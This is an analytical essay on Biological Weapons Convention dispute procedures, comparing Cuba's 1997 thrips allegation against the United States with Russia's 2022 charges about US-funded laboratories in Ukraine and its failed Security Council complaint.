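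Tamayo's 1999 *Miami Herald* article on the case described the views of ten of these states. Eight Western countries found the charge false or unproven. China and Vietnam said they could not draw "definite conclusions" from the evidence. Tamayo called the ten a review panel, but they were governments that had chosen to comment.

Their answers closely followed political lines. The states that rejected the charge were Western, while the two that declined to decide, China and Vietnam, had communist governments like Cuba's. The Western answers may still have been right, since the evidence was weak. But governments with different loyalties had read the same two sets of papers, and nobody had given them anything independent. China and Vietnam had little reason to spare the United States, so it is perhaps more telling that they did not say Cuba was right.

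According to UNIDIR, the one-month deadline and the decision to let Cuba and the United States answer the observations helped the process along. The chair and vice-chairs met in October, November and December to consider what they had received. On 15 December Soutar wrote to all the parties that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion" about Cuba's concerns, citing the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time. He also wrote that the parties had fulfilled Article V impartially and openly, and that the experience showed how much they needed an effective protocol.

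Soutar's two reasons, complexity and the passage of time, are fair but incomplete. Some of the questions were complex, such as how far thrips can drift on the wind, but whether a particular aeroplane had a smoke generator was a simple question. Time had passed, but the parties had used none of it to collect evidence of their own.

### Zilinskas's study

The most thorough examination of the evidence was a 55-page article published in 1999 by Raymond Zilinskas, a microbiologist who had taken part in two UN inspection missions to Iraq. It covered 12 allegations of American biological attack that Cuba had made since 1962. The thrips case was the only one Cuba had pursued through the treaty.

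Zilinskas collected Cuba's claims from official documents, Castro's speeches and reports to the UN, and compared them with what scientists knew about each disease or pest. For each allegation, he asked whether nature, trade or human error could explain the outbreak. According to Tamayo, he concluded that an American attack was unlikely to have caused any of the 12 outbreaks.

Cuba had blamed sabotage of a vaccine for a 1962 outbreak of Newcastle disease in its poultry, but Zilinskas thought poor manufacturing was a better explanation. He reasoned that a fungal rust that struck sugar cane in 1979 had probably done more damage because the government had ordered farmers to plant a variety that gave more sugar but was less resistant to the fungus. He also noted that Cuba had bought less insecticide in the late 1970s, shortly before an epidemic of dengue fever, which mosquitoes carry, and that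 most of the diseases were already present in neighbouring countries.

Zilinskas also noted that only one Cuban scientist, the head of the country's tropical medicine institute, had put their name to a charge of biological attack. He took this as a sign that Cuba's own experts did not believe the charges. Their silence is suggestive, but scientists in a one-party state may keep quiet for other reasons, and those who had never seen the evidence may have found it safer to say nothing.

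For his study, Zilinskas did not visit Cuba, examine the farms or test any insects, and he wrote that it was impossible to disprove the allegations. He could use only what Cuba had published, and Cuba had never released the most basic scientific data. In the dengue case, it had also declined to provide blood samples that could have helped trace the epidemic. A government that withholds such data while accusing another invites doubt, but the missing data might have either supported or weakened Cuba's allegations.

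His conclusion is still the best available. It fits the evidence about Florida and the timing of the infestation, and it does not depend on trusting the State Department. But he was judging what was probable, working from a library two years later, and his judgement could not have the authority of a finding by investigators both governments had accepted.

### The tests nobody ordered

Investigators would not have needed access to secret laboratories to learn more. Zanders lists several steps that neither side took, and others follow from what the two governments were disputing:

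- **The aircraft:** an inspector could have checked whether it had a smoke generator and when mechanics had installed it.
- **The fuel:** receipts from Florida and Grand Cayman could have shown how much the pilot loaded and whether the main tanks alone could have held it.
- **The spraying system:** engineers could have tested whether it could release live insects or their eggs. Cuba does not seem to have challenged the United States to prove that it couldn't, and the United States did not raise the subject.
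- **The insects:** a laboratory could have compared their genes with those of thrips from Florida, Haiti, Jamaica and Asia.
- **The farms:** outside specialists could have searched western Cuba's plant-health records and old samples for signs that the pest had arrived before October.

The genetic comparison would have been the most interesting, though it might not have decided the case. The insect had reached the Caribbean only about a decade earlier, so its populations there may have differed very little. Even a clear match with Florida would have fitted both natural spread and release from the aeroplane, which had come from Florida. A match with an Asian population found nowhere else in the region would have been much harder for the United States to explain. The farm records could have settled the case in the United States' favour, since a single specimen from the summer of 1996 would have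 shown that the aeroplane did not introduce the pest.

Neither government pressed for any of this. The United States maintained that it had nothing to answer for, and it may not have wanted to set a precedent of opening its aircraft to inspection whenever an adversary made a claim. But if it was innocent, it had a good deal to gain by calling for an independent team to examine the insects in Cuba, because Cuba would then have had to grant the access.

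Cuba had the stronger reason to insist but dropped its request almost at once. It didn't ask the Secretary-General to investigate, though his mechanism covered alleged use, or go to the Security Council, where the United States had a veto. By leaving the matter open, Cuba also kept an accusation that nobody had disproved. An outside investigation might have traced the pest to an imported cargo, which would have discredited the accusation and forced Cuba to admit that its own plant quarantine had failed.

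Cuba had also benefited from the process. More than 80 governments had received its complaint, its deputy foreign minister had led the delegation that presented it, and the United States had had to reply in front of them. The United States could point out that there had been no finding against it, so neither country had much to gain from another round.

Meanwhile, the FAO had agreed to a $176,000 project to help Cuba fight the insect. An official of Cuba's agriculture ministry said in Acosta (2000), *DEVELOPMENT-CUBA*, that the country had brought the pest under control with the FAO's help. By then, Cuba was hoping to export the biological pesticides it had developed during the effort.

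## Russia's 2022 charge about laboratories in Ukraine

Russia asked for a formal consultative meeting in June 2022, four months after it invaded Ukraine. No government had asked for one since Cuba, 25 years earlier. Russia alleged that the United States had been paying Ukrainian laboratories to work on biological weapons, but it did not allege that anyone had used one.

### Who owned the laboratories and who paid

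When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left weapons, laboratories and weapons scientists scattered across its successor states. That year the United States started the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme to keep all three away from criminals and hostile governments. According to Zanders, the programme began with nuclear weapons and later expanded to chemical and biological ones. It also offered civilian research to weapons scientists who had lost their income and might otherwise have sold their skills.

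Russia once took part in much the same kind of project that it later called military. In 1994 it set up a science centre in Moscow with the European Union, Japan and the United States to support former weapons scientists, and in 2010 it announced that it would leave. According to Quinn (2022), in *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges*, the US delegation told the 2022 meeting that joint biological research with Russia had continued until Russia ended it in 2014.

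In August 2005 the US Department of Defense and Ukraine's health ministry signed an agreement to stop the spread of technology, pathogens and expertise that could help someone make biological weapons. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which runs the programme for the department, describes the results in its fact sheet *Ukraine Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*. The department paid for better security at Ukrainian laboratories that kept dangerous microbes, and helped Ukraine detect and report outbreaks. It also supported 46 "laboratories, facilities and diagnostic sites" for the health and agriculture ministries and gave the defence ministry three mobile laboratories.

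DTRA states that Ukraine's government owned and operated all these sites. Snopes' *Ukraine, US Biolabs, and an Ongoing Russian Disinformation Campaign* (2022) quotes Ukraine's security service as saying that the state budget finances them and that they answer to the health ministry and the food safety service. Most were small. *Russia, China and Tucker Carlson lack evidence on Ukraine bioweapons labs* (Greenberg and Cercone, 2022) found that about a dozen studied microbes that can kill people or animals, while the others diagnosed infections.

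A suspicious neighbour could still worry, because the money came from a foreign defence department and the collections included anthrax and other germs that weapons programmes have used. Neither fact amounts to a breach, because a breach of Article I depends on the purpose of the work. But a government securing a dangerous collection may buy the same freezers, locks and training as one building up a weapons stock, so an accuser could present security work as a weapons programme without inventing any of the equipment.

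### A charge older than the war

Russia had been making similar accusations for a decade, at first mainly against Georgia. In 2011 a US-funded public health laboratory opened outside Tbilisi, the Georgian capital. It was later named after Richard Lugar, a US senator who had sponsored the threat reduction programme. In 2012 the head of Russia's consumer protection agency accused Georgia of deliberately releasing African swine fever in southern Russia, according to the health policy website Think Global Health. In 2014 the Russian defence ministry accused the United States of running a secret biological weapons laboratory in Georgia. Georgia let foreign experts visit the Lugar laboratory, but the accusations continued.

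The campaign about Ukraine started soon after the one about Georgia. Zanders traces it to an October 2013 online article that attacked plans for a laboratory near Merefa, outside Kharkiv, and linked them to a supposed US scheme to ship other countries' microbe collections to America. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Bulgarian journalist Dilyana Gaytandzhieva published several pieces on US-funded research in Ukraine, with copies of documents that Russia later used as evidence. Zanders thinks some of these documents may have come from an anti-plague station in Crimea.

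At the BWC's annual meeting in November 2021, Russia and China complained of "military biomedical activities" by the United States and its allies near their borders. The United States called this a distortion of the facts and submitted a paper describing its programme, according to *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022), a briefing published for the consultative meeting. On 4 February 2022, less than three weeks before the invasion, the Russian and Chinese presidents repeated the complaint in a joint statement.

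Russia had therefore reached its conclusion well before its army captured any laboratory files. It did not read the files with an open mind, and other governments had reason to check whether they supported what Russia said about them. The charge could still be true, since a government may suspect something for years and then find proof.

### What Russia alleged

On 6 March 2022 the Russian defence ministry announced that staff at Ukrainian laboratories had told it that plague, anthrax, cholera and other germs were urgently destroyed on 24 February, the day of the invasion. SSPC's *'Russia -USA-Ukraine' Chemical and Biological (Dis)informtion* (2023), a compilation of material on the dispute, reproduces the news agency report of the announcement. Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov, who commanded Russia's nuclear, biological and chemical protection troops, then presented documents at a series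 of briefings. Russia sent these documents to the UN and to the other parties to the convention.

Russia set out its full case in working papers for the September meeting. The Russian Federation's *Questions to Ukraine regarding compliance with obligations* (2022) said that Russia had more than 2,000 pages of documents, and that these confirmed that 46 laboratories had researched especially dangerous infections under US control. DTRA gave the same number, but it was counting every site it had helped, including those that only diagnosed disease. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, found that a former presenter on Russian state television had described the Pentagon's figure in June 2022 as an admission.

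Russia argued that Ukraine kept more microbes than any peaceful purpose could justify, and that it studied potential weapons agents rather than the diseases that affected its people. Russia said the US military chose the research topics, could obtain the strains and could keep the results secret. It also said that Americans and Ukrainians were developing ways to deliver germs to a target, and that Ukraine had destroyed its stocks to hide the evidence. Russia concluded that both countries had broken Article I, and that the United States had also broken Article IV, which requires each party to prevent banned activity anywhere under its jurisdiction or control.

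Russia's case was circumstantial. It relied on many facts taken together, most of which the United States and Ukraine had no reason to deny. In its questions to the two governments, Russia cited no order to make a weapon, no record of a test and no account of large-scale production.

Zanders found that many of the documents Russia described as secret had been available for years on the websites of the US embassy in Kyiv and of a research funding centre there. The United States had also mentioned such projects in its reports to the convention's meetings, and Ukraine had described its disease surveillance in four papers in 2004. Russia's criticism of the yearly confidence-building reports was stronger, because the United States had omitted its projects abroad from them. But Russia later proposed a new form for work of this kind, which suggests that the existing forms did not clearly cover it.

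### Birds, patents and blood samples

The documents included descriptions of two research projects, UP-4 and P-781, on diseases carried by migratory birds and bats. In *Questions to the United States regarding compliance with the obligations* (2022), Russia called these animals possible "delivery means" and pointed out that the study areas included regions on the Russian border. The United States replied that two projects on migratory birds had collected data on avian diseases as part of a long-term effort, encouraged by the World Health Organization (WHO), to understand how avian influenza spreads.

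The American explanation is much more likely. Health officials want to know which infections migrating birds carry because the birds cross borders. The birds would be almost useless as weapons, because nobody can control where a flock lands and they would infect Ukraine's own farms on the way.

Russia made a similar inference when it objected to a project on African swine fever among wild boar near the Russian and Belarusian borders. It noted that the disease had cost Russia more than 47 billion roubles between 2008 and 2021. Ukrainian vets had a strong reason to study wild boar near the border, because the disease was doing so much damage on the other side. Russia called this project TAP-6, but in the list of questions at the end of the same paper, it used that name for a project on glanders, a disease of horses.

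Russia based its claim about delivery systems partly on patents, including one the US patent office granted in 2015 for a drone that would carry a container of infected mosquitoes and release them over enemy troops. Russia argued that US law requires a complete description of an actual machine, so someone must have developed the container. The United States answered that a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention but doesn't give anyone permission to make it. It added that other parties, including Russia, had granted similar patents, and suggested discussing how patent offices should handle them.

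The American reply about the patent was legally sound but incomplete. An inventor has to describe an invention well enough for a specialist to make it, but doesn't have to build it, so the patent is not evidence that the drone exists. The patent also has no apparent connection with a laboratory in Ukraine. Still, a government that has promised never to develop equipment for spreading germs looks careless when it grants a patent for such equipment.

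The exchange also shows that Russia called a question unanswered even after receiving a reply. It told the 2022 meeting that its question about the drone patent was still unanswered. But in a March briefing, circulated by Nebenzia (2022) in *Letter dated 1 April 2022*, Kirillov had acknowledged that Russia asked about such patents in 2018 and received a reply, which he dismissed as a formality. The 2018 reply made the same point as the 2022 one, that granting a patent does not breach the convention.

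Kirillov also suggested that Americans had experimented on Ukrainians. He cited a project called UP-8, which tested people's blood for signs of infection with viruses such as Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever. He acknowledged that the research plan involved only standard blood sampling, but pointed to a rule that researchers must report any death among the volunteers within 24 hours, and said Russia could not "rule out" that researchers were really infecting people. DTRA denies sponsoring any human experimentation. The reporting rule is weak evidence for his theory, since ethics committees routinely require researchers to report deaths and injuries even in studies where none are expected.

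Russia also complained that Ukrainian samples had gone abroad. Its two working papers for the United States differed about the terms of the 2005 agreement. One said that the agreement required Ukraine to send copies of all the strains it collected, while the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) said that Ukraine had to send strains if the United States asked for them. The second paper also raised the possibility that the United States might ask for unusually virulent strains, which would be suspicious, but gave no example of such a request. The Russian Ministry of Defence (2024) later published slides that list thousands of vials of human serum and some bat samples among the exports. Researchers test serum, the liquid part of blood, to learn which infections people have had.

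### The destroyed samples

The emergency destruction was probably the most damaging part of the story for Ukraine, because it had happened. Kirillov said that five laboratories in Kyiv had sent part of their collections to the United States and destroyed the rest under a health ministry order of 24 February. In March, Victoria Nuland, a senior US diplomat, told a Senate committee that she was worried about Russian troops capturing research materials, and Russia cited her concern as a sign that the laboratories had something to hide.

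Zanders's simpler explanation is that the scientists were following WHO advice to prevent an accident. A missile strike or untrained soldiers opening the wrong freezer could have caused one. Nuland's remark fits this explanation equally well, since anthrax in the hands of an invading army is worrying whatever its owners kept it for.

The timing also fits a safety precaution, since Ukraine's ministry gave the order on the day the attack began, when the danger to the buildings became immediate. A government hiding a weapons programme would have had good reason to destroy its cultures earlier, in the months when Russian troops were gathering at the border. But once the cultures were destroyed, Ukraine could no longer show them to anyone who wanted to check what they were.

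### The Odessa collection and the biologists who read the files

Russia's most detailed evidence concerned the Mechnikov Anti-Plague Institute in Odessa. Inspectors from Ukraine's health ministry visited it in December 2018 and counted 654 strains in its part of the national collection: 422 of cholera, 189 of tularemia (a bacterial infection people can catch from wild animals and ticks), 32 of anthrax and 11 of brucellosis, which spreads from livestock. They complained that the institute had no records of the strains' condition and could not justify keeping so many duplicate tubes. It had used the living collection for only one study that year. Russia concluded that the stock had no peaceful justification.

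The inspectors had described a badly run collection, not a weapons stock. Someone making a weapon would want a large quantity of one well-understood strain, but the institute did not know what condition its strains were in. Russia's own paper included an innocent explanation for some of the material. It had come from a defunct factory in Odessa that used it to make diagnostic and similar products, and a commission that should have decided in 2002 whether it was worth keeping never did the work.

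Russia was also careless with the details. It dated the inspectors' report to February 2018, ten months before their visit, presumably meaning February 2019. In its paper for Ukraine, it counted 422 cholera strains and 497 cholera storage units, but in its paper for the United States, it counted 422 storage units. These errors do not disprove the accusation, but they are surprising in a formal charge that Russia had been preparing for months.

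Russia's claim that Ukraine was studying the wrong diseases has a similar weakness. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *On the sanitary and epidemiological situation in Ukraine* (2022) gives many figures on measles, polio, tuberculosis and HIV, which were far more common than anthrax. But it also lists cholera among Ukraine's most urgent problems, describes an outbreak of 54 cases in Mariupol in 2011, and states that tularemia occurs naturally throughout the country. Cholera and tularemia were the two largest groups of strains in Odessa. In any case, a programme meant to secure dangerous germs would concentrate on those rather than on measles, which is handled by vaccination campaigns.

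Ten Russian biologists, some still living in Russia, examined the documents that the defence ministry had published by mid-March 2022. They concluded that the documents described relatively harmless collections for public health research, and publicly accused their government of lying, as The Intercept (2022) reported. In an open letter quoted by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, Russian scientists said that the listed strains were common in microbiology laboratories and called on Russian media to stop spreading the story.

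Their judgement deserves considerable weight because they understood both the science and the language of the documents, and had much to lose by contradicting their government in wartime. (In the Cuban case, Zilinskas could only guess at what the silence of Cuba's scientists meant.) They had seen only the documents Russia released, so they could not say what else might exist in Ukraine. But Russia chose those documents and had good reason to release the strongest first.

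The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2022), a network of organisations that monitors the treaty, reported in April that several analysts with decades of experience of such allegations had found that the published material did not support Russia's charge. It added that the parties should still examine the allegations carefully and settle them quickly, because an untested charge weakens confidence in the treaty.

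### Sixteen days of consultation

By June 2022 Russia had raised the matter three times in the Security Council, but Zanders found no sign that it had consulted either accused government. On 13 June Russia sent the United States a diplomatic note with documents attached and asked for a reply within ten days. The United States replied on the tenth day that the documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable". It asked for legible copies and promised an answer within 30 days of receiving them. It also complained that the note contained assertions but no questions.

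Russia refused five days later. The next day, 29 June, it requested a formal consultative meeting. The bilateral consultation had lasted 16 days, and there seems to have been none with Ukraine.

The American request may have been partly a way to gain time, since the United States also said that the documents were publicly available and that Russia had misread them. But Russia could have tested this by sending better copies. That would have taken perhaps a month, and Russia could then have shown the other parties either an answer or a clear refusal. Cuba had waited six months after its first note before it asked for a meeting.

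The meeting opened on 26 August for procedural business and resumed on 5 September. Eighty-nine parties and Syria took part. György Molnár of Hungary chaired the meeting, with vice-chairs from Britain, Canada, China and Moldova. Russia presented its case on 5 September, and Ukraine and the United States replied that day and the next. On 7 September, 42 other parties and Syria gave their views.

The sessions were private, as in 1997, but this time governments could publish their papers. More than 70 are available, including Russia's questions and the American and Ukrainian replies, according to Lentzos's detailed study of the meeting, *Biological weapon allegations*. Little from the 1997 meeting was public beyond a short report and a letter. Think Global Health later argued that the parties should treat the openness of 2022 as a minimum for any future meeting. This improvement would be easy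 to make, and it would help outsiders, who can find an inconsistency such as the two meanings of TAP-6 only if they can read the papers.

### How the governments divided

Lentzos read all the available statements and sorted the governments by what they actually said. Russia was the only one to allege that the United States and Ukraine had broken the treaty. The other governments that took a position fell into three groups:

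- **Eight backed Russia's use of the procedure** and thought that the United States and Ukraine still had questions to answer. They were Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe.
- **Forty-two rejected the allegations.** Thirty-five of them did so through a statement that the Czech Republic read for the European Union and countries that agreed with it.
- **Twelve neither supported nor rejected the allegations** but endorsed the treaty and its consultation procedure. Many of them wanted a system of verification.

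Another 25 states attended the meeting without publishing a view. Some may have spoken privately, or preferred not to offend either side. Iraq and Jordan stayed silent, although a week earlier they had joined the United States and Ukraine in a statement praising threat reduction work.

Support for Russia was weaker than the number eight suggests. China was the most active supporter and added its own list of questions for the United States. Iran only defended Russia's right to ask for a meeting and suggested that the United States provide clarifications. States that rejected the charge were much blunter. Switzerland found Russia's conclusions "neither convincing nor credible", and Canada said in its *Statement by Canada to Formal Article V Consultative Meeting* (Global Affairs Canada, 2022) that US-supported work in Ukraine was fully consistent with the treaty.

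Both sides published counts that favoured them after the meeting. The US State Department's statement, *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Price, 2022), says that more than 35 of the 42 speakers noted the importance of cooperation like that between the United States and Ukraine, which a government could do without taking any view of the charge. A slide in the Russian Ministry of Defence's *U.S. Military Biological Activities* (2023) counts 43 delegations, of which 22 supposedly voted in favour or abstained and 21 voted against. The meeting's report records no vote. Russia seems to have counted every speaker once, whether it spoke for one country or for dozens, and then added the neutral speakers to its supporters.

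### New questions and an early verdict

Ukraine and the United States had prepared answers to the concerns Russia had notified to them. According to Zanders, the Russian delegation kept raising others during the meeting, which exasperated delegates from every region. One senior diplomat told him that Russia repeatedly interrupted other speakers, especially when they mentioned the war. Zanders has advised the Belgian and EU delegations and was not a neutral observer, but the published papers also show how many subjects Russia had brought in. One was a Ukrainian company's question to a manufacturer in December 2021 about whether a Turkish drone could carry spraying equipment with a capacity of more than 20 litres. Russia treated this as the development of a weapon, though the company had only made an enquiry.

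New questions are not in themselves a sign of bad faith, because an honest investigator also follows up on what an answer reveals. Russia's prepared statement is harder to excuse. On 5 September, the first day of argument, its delegation was already circulating a draft that regretted the outcome of the meeting. Ward (2022), the head of the US delegation, said in *Right of Reply* that before Ukraine and the United States had begun their joint presentation, the draft declared that they had failed to answer.

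Belarus presented the finished statement on the last day on behalf of eight countries. These were Russia and the countries that had backed its use of the procedure, except Iran. The statement, published by the Russian Foreign Ministry as *Joint Statement on the Results of the Consultative meeting* (2022), said that questions about US military biological activities remained unresolved and called for the use of every procedure in the convention, including Article VI. It did not say that anyone had broken the treaty, and Russia probably could not have found even seven co-sponsors for a text that did.

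The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting then adopted a report in which it welcomed all three countries' efforts to clarify their positions and stated that "no consensus was reached" on the outcome. The head of the Russian delegation said the overwhelming majority of Russia's claims had gone unanswered, while the United States considered them dispelled by the consultation.

### Cuba's charge and Russia's

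Both meetings ended without a finding, but Cuba's charge was testable because it specified an aeroplane, a morning, a pest and a stretch of farmland. Russia alleged a programme at dozens of sites over 17 years, and its argument depended on what the people running them intended. Ukraine could have cleared one laboratory and still faced the same charge about the other 45. Truthful answers also helped Russia a little, because the United States had to confirm that it paid for the work and Ukraine had to confirm that it kept anthrax.

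Russia could not turn to the UN Secretary-General's investigators, as Cuba could have, because it did not allege that biological weapons had been used.

Cuba also kept to the same accusation. It added technical arguments during 1997, but the United States knew from the first note what it had to explain. Russia, by contrast, expanded its charge as Ukraine and the United States answered it. Adding questions gives an accuser a lasting advantage, because it takes a minute to ask why a scientist froze a particular tube and may take weeks to find out. As long as the accuser can add questions, it can truthfully say that some remain unanswered.

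The war made the greatest difference. Cuba and the United States were hostile but at peace, and Cuba could drop the matter without giving up much. Russia's leaders had cited the laboratories to justify an invasion. On 16 March President Vladimir Putin said that Ukraine had been creating components of biological weapons near Russia's border, and in May Russia's UN ambassador told the Security Council that only the military operation had stopped this work. If Russia had accepted the answers in September, it would have withdrawn one of its stated reasons for a war it was still fighting. Goldblat had predicted in 1972 that consultation would fail between countries at war, and the 2022 meeting fits that prediction better than the 1997 meeting does.

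The war probably influenced the other governments too. Many of the 42 that rejected the charge were arming Ukraine or imposing sanctions on Russia, and in the British statement Liddle (2022) discussed the invasion before any laboratory. Their conclusion was well founded on the published evidence, but some of them would have been reluctant to side with Russia even if its evidence had been better. Cuba, which had failed to persuade a similar group of Western governments in 1997, joined Russia's statement.

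## Russia's complaint to the Security Council

On 24 October 2022, six weeks after the consultative meeting closed, Russia used the treaty's other procedure for accusations and lodged a complaint with the UN Security Council under Article VI. It was the first Article VI complaint in the treaty's 47 years. Nine days later the Council voted on Russia's proposal for an investigation, which received two of the nine votes it needed.

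### What Article VI asks of an accuser

Under Article VI, a party that "finds" that another party "is acting in breach" of the treaty may lodge a complaint with the Security Council. The complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity" and ask the Council to consider it. Every party promises to cooperate in any investigation that the Council "may initiate" based on the complaint, and the Council must tell the parties the results.

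Zanders (2018), in *The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'*, notes that the accuser has to be certain of a breach, while the Council remains free to do nothing. This is odd, because a state that could already prove a breach would have little need of an investigation. Outsiders looking at another country's laboratories can usually only suspect a breach, so they have to claim more than they know to use the article. Britain's 1969 draft treaty was more realistic. Zanders shows that it would have required only that the complaining party "believes" another has broken the treaty.

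The provision on evidence is also vague. A complaint "should" include evidence, which is weaker than "shall", and the parties have never agreed on what kind or how strong it has to be. Each Council member can therefore set its own standard.

The article also doesn't name an investigator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in a factsheet that the Council may ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate, but it doesn't have to.

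A party can complain to the Security Council without holding a consultative meeting first. The Council then takes over the matter from the other parties, and the treaty has no procedure for returning it to them if the Council fails to act. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the convention's own governing bodies examine a concern and can then refer a grave case to the Council.

### The companion resolution

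Britain had tried to deal with the veto in advance. Along with its draft treaty, it circulated a draft Security Council resolution that would have told the Secretary-General to investigate "without delay" whenever a party complained of a biological attack on itself. Once adopted, the resolution would have covered all future complaints, so the Council would not have had to vote on each inquiry and no permanent member could have vetoed one.

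The resolution's text ruled out vetoes only for complaints from victims, though Zanders describes it as a way to rule them out. If a party complained of anything else, such as secret production, the Secretary-General would have investigated only at the Council's request, which a permanent member could have vetoed. Fred Mulley, the British minister who presented the draft, explained the difference on practical grounds: a victim would open its own territory to investigators, but a state accused of making weapons might well refuse.

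The resolution would have helped Cuba much more than Russia. In 1997 Cuba said it had suffered an attack, so the Secretary-General would have had to investigate regardless of what the United States thought. But Russia's charge in 2022 was about work inside laboratories, and the Council would still have had to vote on it.

The negotiators eventually dropped the resolution. In March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a treaty that let a party ask the Council only for "consideration" of a complaint. Nigeria warned that July that a permanent member might use its veto to delay or prevent an investigation. The Netherlands wanted experts to establish the facts before a complaint reached the Council, so that the accusation would not become political too early. Argentina, Brazil, Italy, Nigeria and Sweden also favoured separating fact-finding from the complaint to the Council, and Japan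 came to support this in August.

*Inherited obstruction*, a 2025 article by the legal scholars Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan and Christian Pippan in the *Journal of Conflict and Security Law*, describes another proposal, under which the permanent members would have given up their veto at least over investigations. This failed too, though the drafters plainly knew that a permanent member could veto an investigation.

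### Meetings from March to October

Russia had been raising its charge in the Council for more than seven months before the complaint came to a vote. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), a briefing by an organisation that follows the Council's work, lists these occasions:

- **11 March:** a formal meeting.
- **18 March:** a second formal meeting.
- **22 March:** a discussion under "any other business".
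- **6 April:** an "Arria-formula" meeting, an informal kind that any member can organise.
- **13 May:** a third formal meeting.
- **27 October:** a fourth formal meeting, on the complaint itself.

At the first meeting, Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the US Defense Department was supervising at least 30 laboratories in Ukraine, where scientists were making plague, anthrax, cholera and other diseases more dangerous. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, told the Council the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Her office, UNODA, said the same at the other three formal meetings. It also acknowledged that it had neither the mandate nor the resources to investigate.

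On 18 March Nebenzia replied that the office was relying on Ukraine's yearly reports under the treaty and could not check their accuracy. In October he mocked the office's ability to gather information.

Nebenzia was right that Ukraine's reports could not show it was innocent. An office with the same sources in the late 1980s would not have been aware of the Soviet programme either. But the reports also could not show that Ukraine was guilty, so Russia still had to supply the evidence.

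Zanders thinks UNODA's statements strongly influenced the other members. They probably gave the statements too much weight, since UNODA cannot inspect anything. But it was still informative that, after seven months of Russian briefings and documents, the UN's own disarmament officials had seen nothing they were willing to call a sign of a weapons programme.

The other members were divided from the start. Albania's delegate warned Russia in March against "a crescendo of allegations". Albania, France and the United States also worried that Russia might be preparing an excuse to use chemical or biological weapons itself. China wanted the Council to look into the charge. The Council's three African members, Gabon, Ghana and Kenya, did too, but were more cautious.

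### The complaint and the proposed commission

Russia announced in the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October that it was preparing a complaint, and lodged it on 24 October. The 309-page complaint contained a letter from Nebenzia, lists of questions for Ukraine and the United States, a draft resolution, and the material that Russia had already shown at press conferences and Council meetings. In the letter, Nebenzia said the two governments had not given the "necessary explanations" in Geneva. France's ambassador later told the Council that Russia had admitted having no new information.

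Under the draft resolution, the Council would have set up a commission of all 15 members to investigate the charge. The commission was to report with recommendations by 30 November and to inform the treaty's review conference, due to open on 28 November. The Council would also have asked the Secretary-General and the treaty's support unit to assist.

The draft resolution left out nearly everything else, including who would chair the commission, what it would examine and how it would reach a conclusion. Quinn (2022), in *Russia Loses Bid for UN Probe of Ukraine, United States*, notes that the draft gave no idea how the investigation would have operated. It was also unclear whether the commission would visit laboratories. Nebenzia spoke on 27 October of "dispatching" the commission, but neither his letter nor the draft mentioned sending anyone to Ukraine.

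Adedeji Ebo, Nakamitsu's deputy, told the Council the same day that the treaty gave no guidance on what type of investigation to conduct and that its parties had never developed any. He said UNODA was ready to support an investigation if the Council started one.

The choice of members was perhaps the proposal's worst feature. The commission would have included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine, which owned the laboratories. The member governments had been arguing about the charge since March, and most had already taken a position in Geneva. Requiring consensus would have led to the same deadlock as at the consultative meeting, and deciding by majority would have resulted in another vote.

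An investigation could also have forced Ukraine to choose between admitting a team that included Russians to its laboratories during a Russian invasion and giving Russia grounds to accuse it of another breach. Article VI obliges every party to cooperate with an investigation that the Council starts, and the draft repeated this obligation.

A UN team would also have needed Ukraine's permission to enter the territory that Russia occupied, as well as Russia's cooperation on the ground. In *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*, written for The Trench shortly after the vote, Zanders recalls that UN investigators could not travel to the Iraqi city of Halabja after Iraq's chemical attack there in 1988, when Iran controlled much of the surrounding region. Samples from the occupied laboratories would have had little value anyway, because Russian forces had held the buildings for months and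 nobody independent could have vouched for what had happened to the freezers and files in that time.

Several members asked Russia to spell out the commission's mandate, structure and methods, because whatever the Council agreed would become the model for later cases. According to Security Council Report, Russia held two rounds of talks, on 26 and 31 October, and on 1 November put its draft forward for a vote unchanged.

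The Trench's explanation is that negotiating these details would have taken too long for the commission to report to the review conference. That may be so, but Russia set the deadline itself. If it mainly wanted the laboratories examined, it could have accepted a later date in return for a better investigation and perhaps more votes. Russia may have thought a Western veto made the effort pointless. Either way, it seems to have cared more about having the proposal on record before the conference than about whether the commission could do its job.

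### The vote and the reasons for it

The Council met late in the afternoon of 2 November and finished in 42 minutes. United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022), the UN's press summary, records the result:

| Vote | Members |
|---|---|
| For (2) | China, Russia |
| Against (3) | France, United Kingdom, United States |
| Abstained (10) | Albania, Brazil, Gabon, Ghana, India, Ireland, Kenya, Mexico, Norway, United Arab Emirates |

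Lentzos writes that Council members voted against Russia's proposal, but only three did. According to Zanders, the ten elected members had agreed beforehand to abstain together to avoid showing their divisions. That left at most five votes in favour, too few for the draft to pass, so the three Western permanent members could vote no simply to show how strongly they objected.

The members that abstained together held quite different opinions. Mexico's ambassador said that Russia had not met the condition in Article VI, because it had produced no evidence in the debate or in the talks on the draft. He also thought it unrealistic to set up a commission and have it report in 28 days, and suggested that Russia take its concerns to the review conference.

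Norway's deputy ambassador, Heimerback (2022), said in *SC: BWC*, the country's explanation of vote, that the documents attached to the complaint consisted mostly of Russia's own assertions and interpretations. In Norway's view, they strongly suggested that the cooperation between Ukraine and the United States was peaceful, and Russia had not shown "probable cause" for an investigation. Heimerback said Norway was abstaining to protect future requests made in good faith. She also objected that Russia had "taken the pen" and written the resolution on its own complaint.

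This last objection is sound, but Russia broke no rule. Any Council member can propose a resolution, so Russia could propose its own. An accuser without a seat, such as Cuba in 1997, would have had to find a member willing to propose one, and that member might have insisted on better terms.

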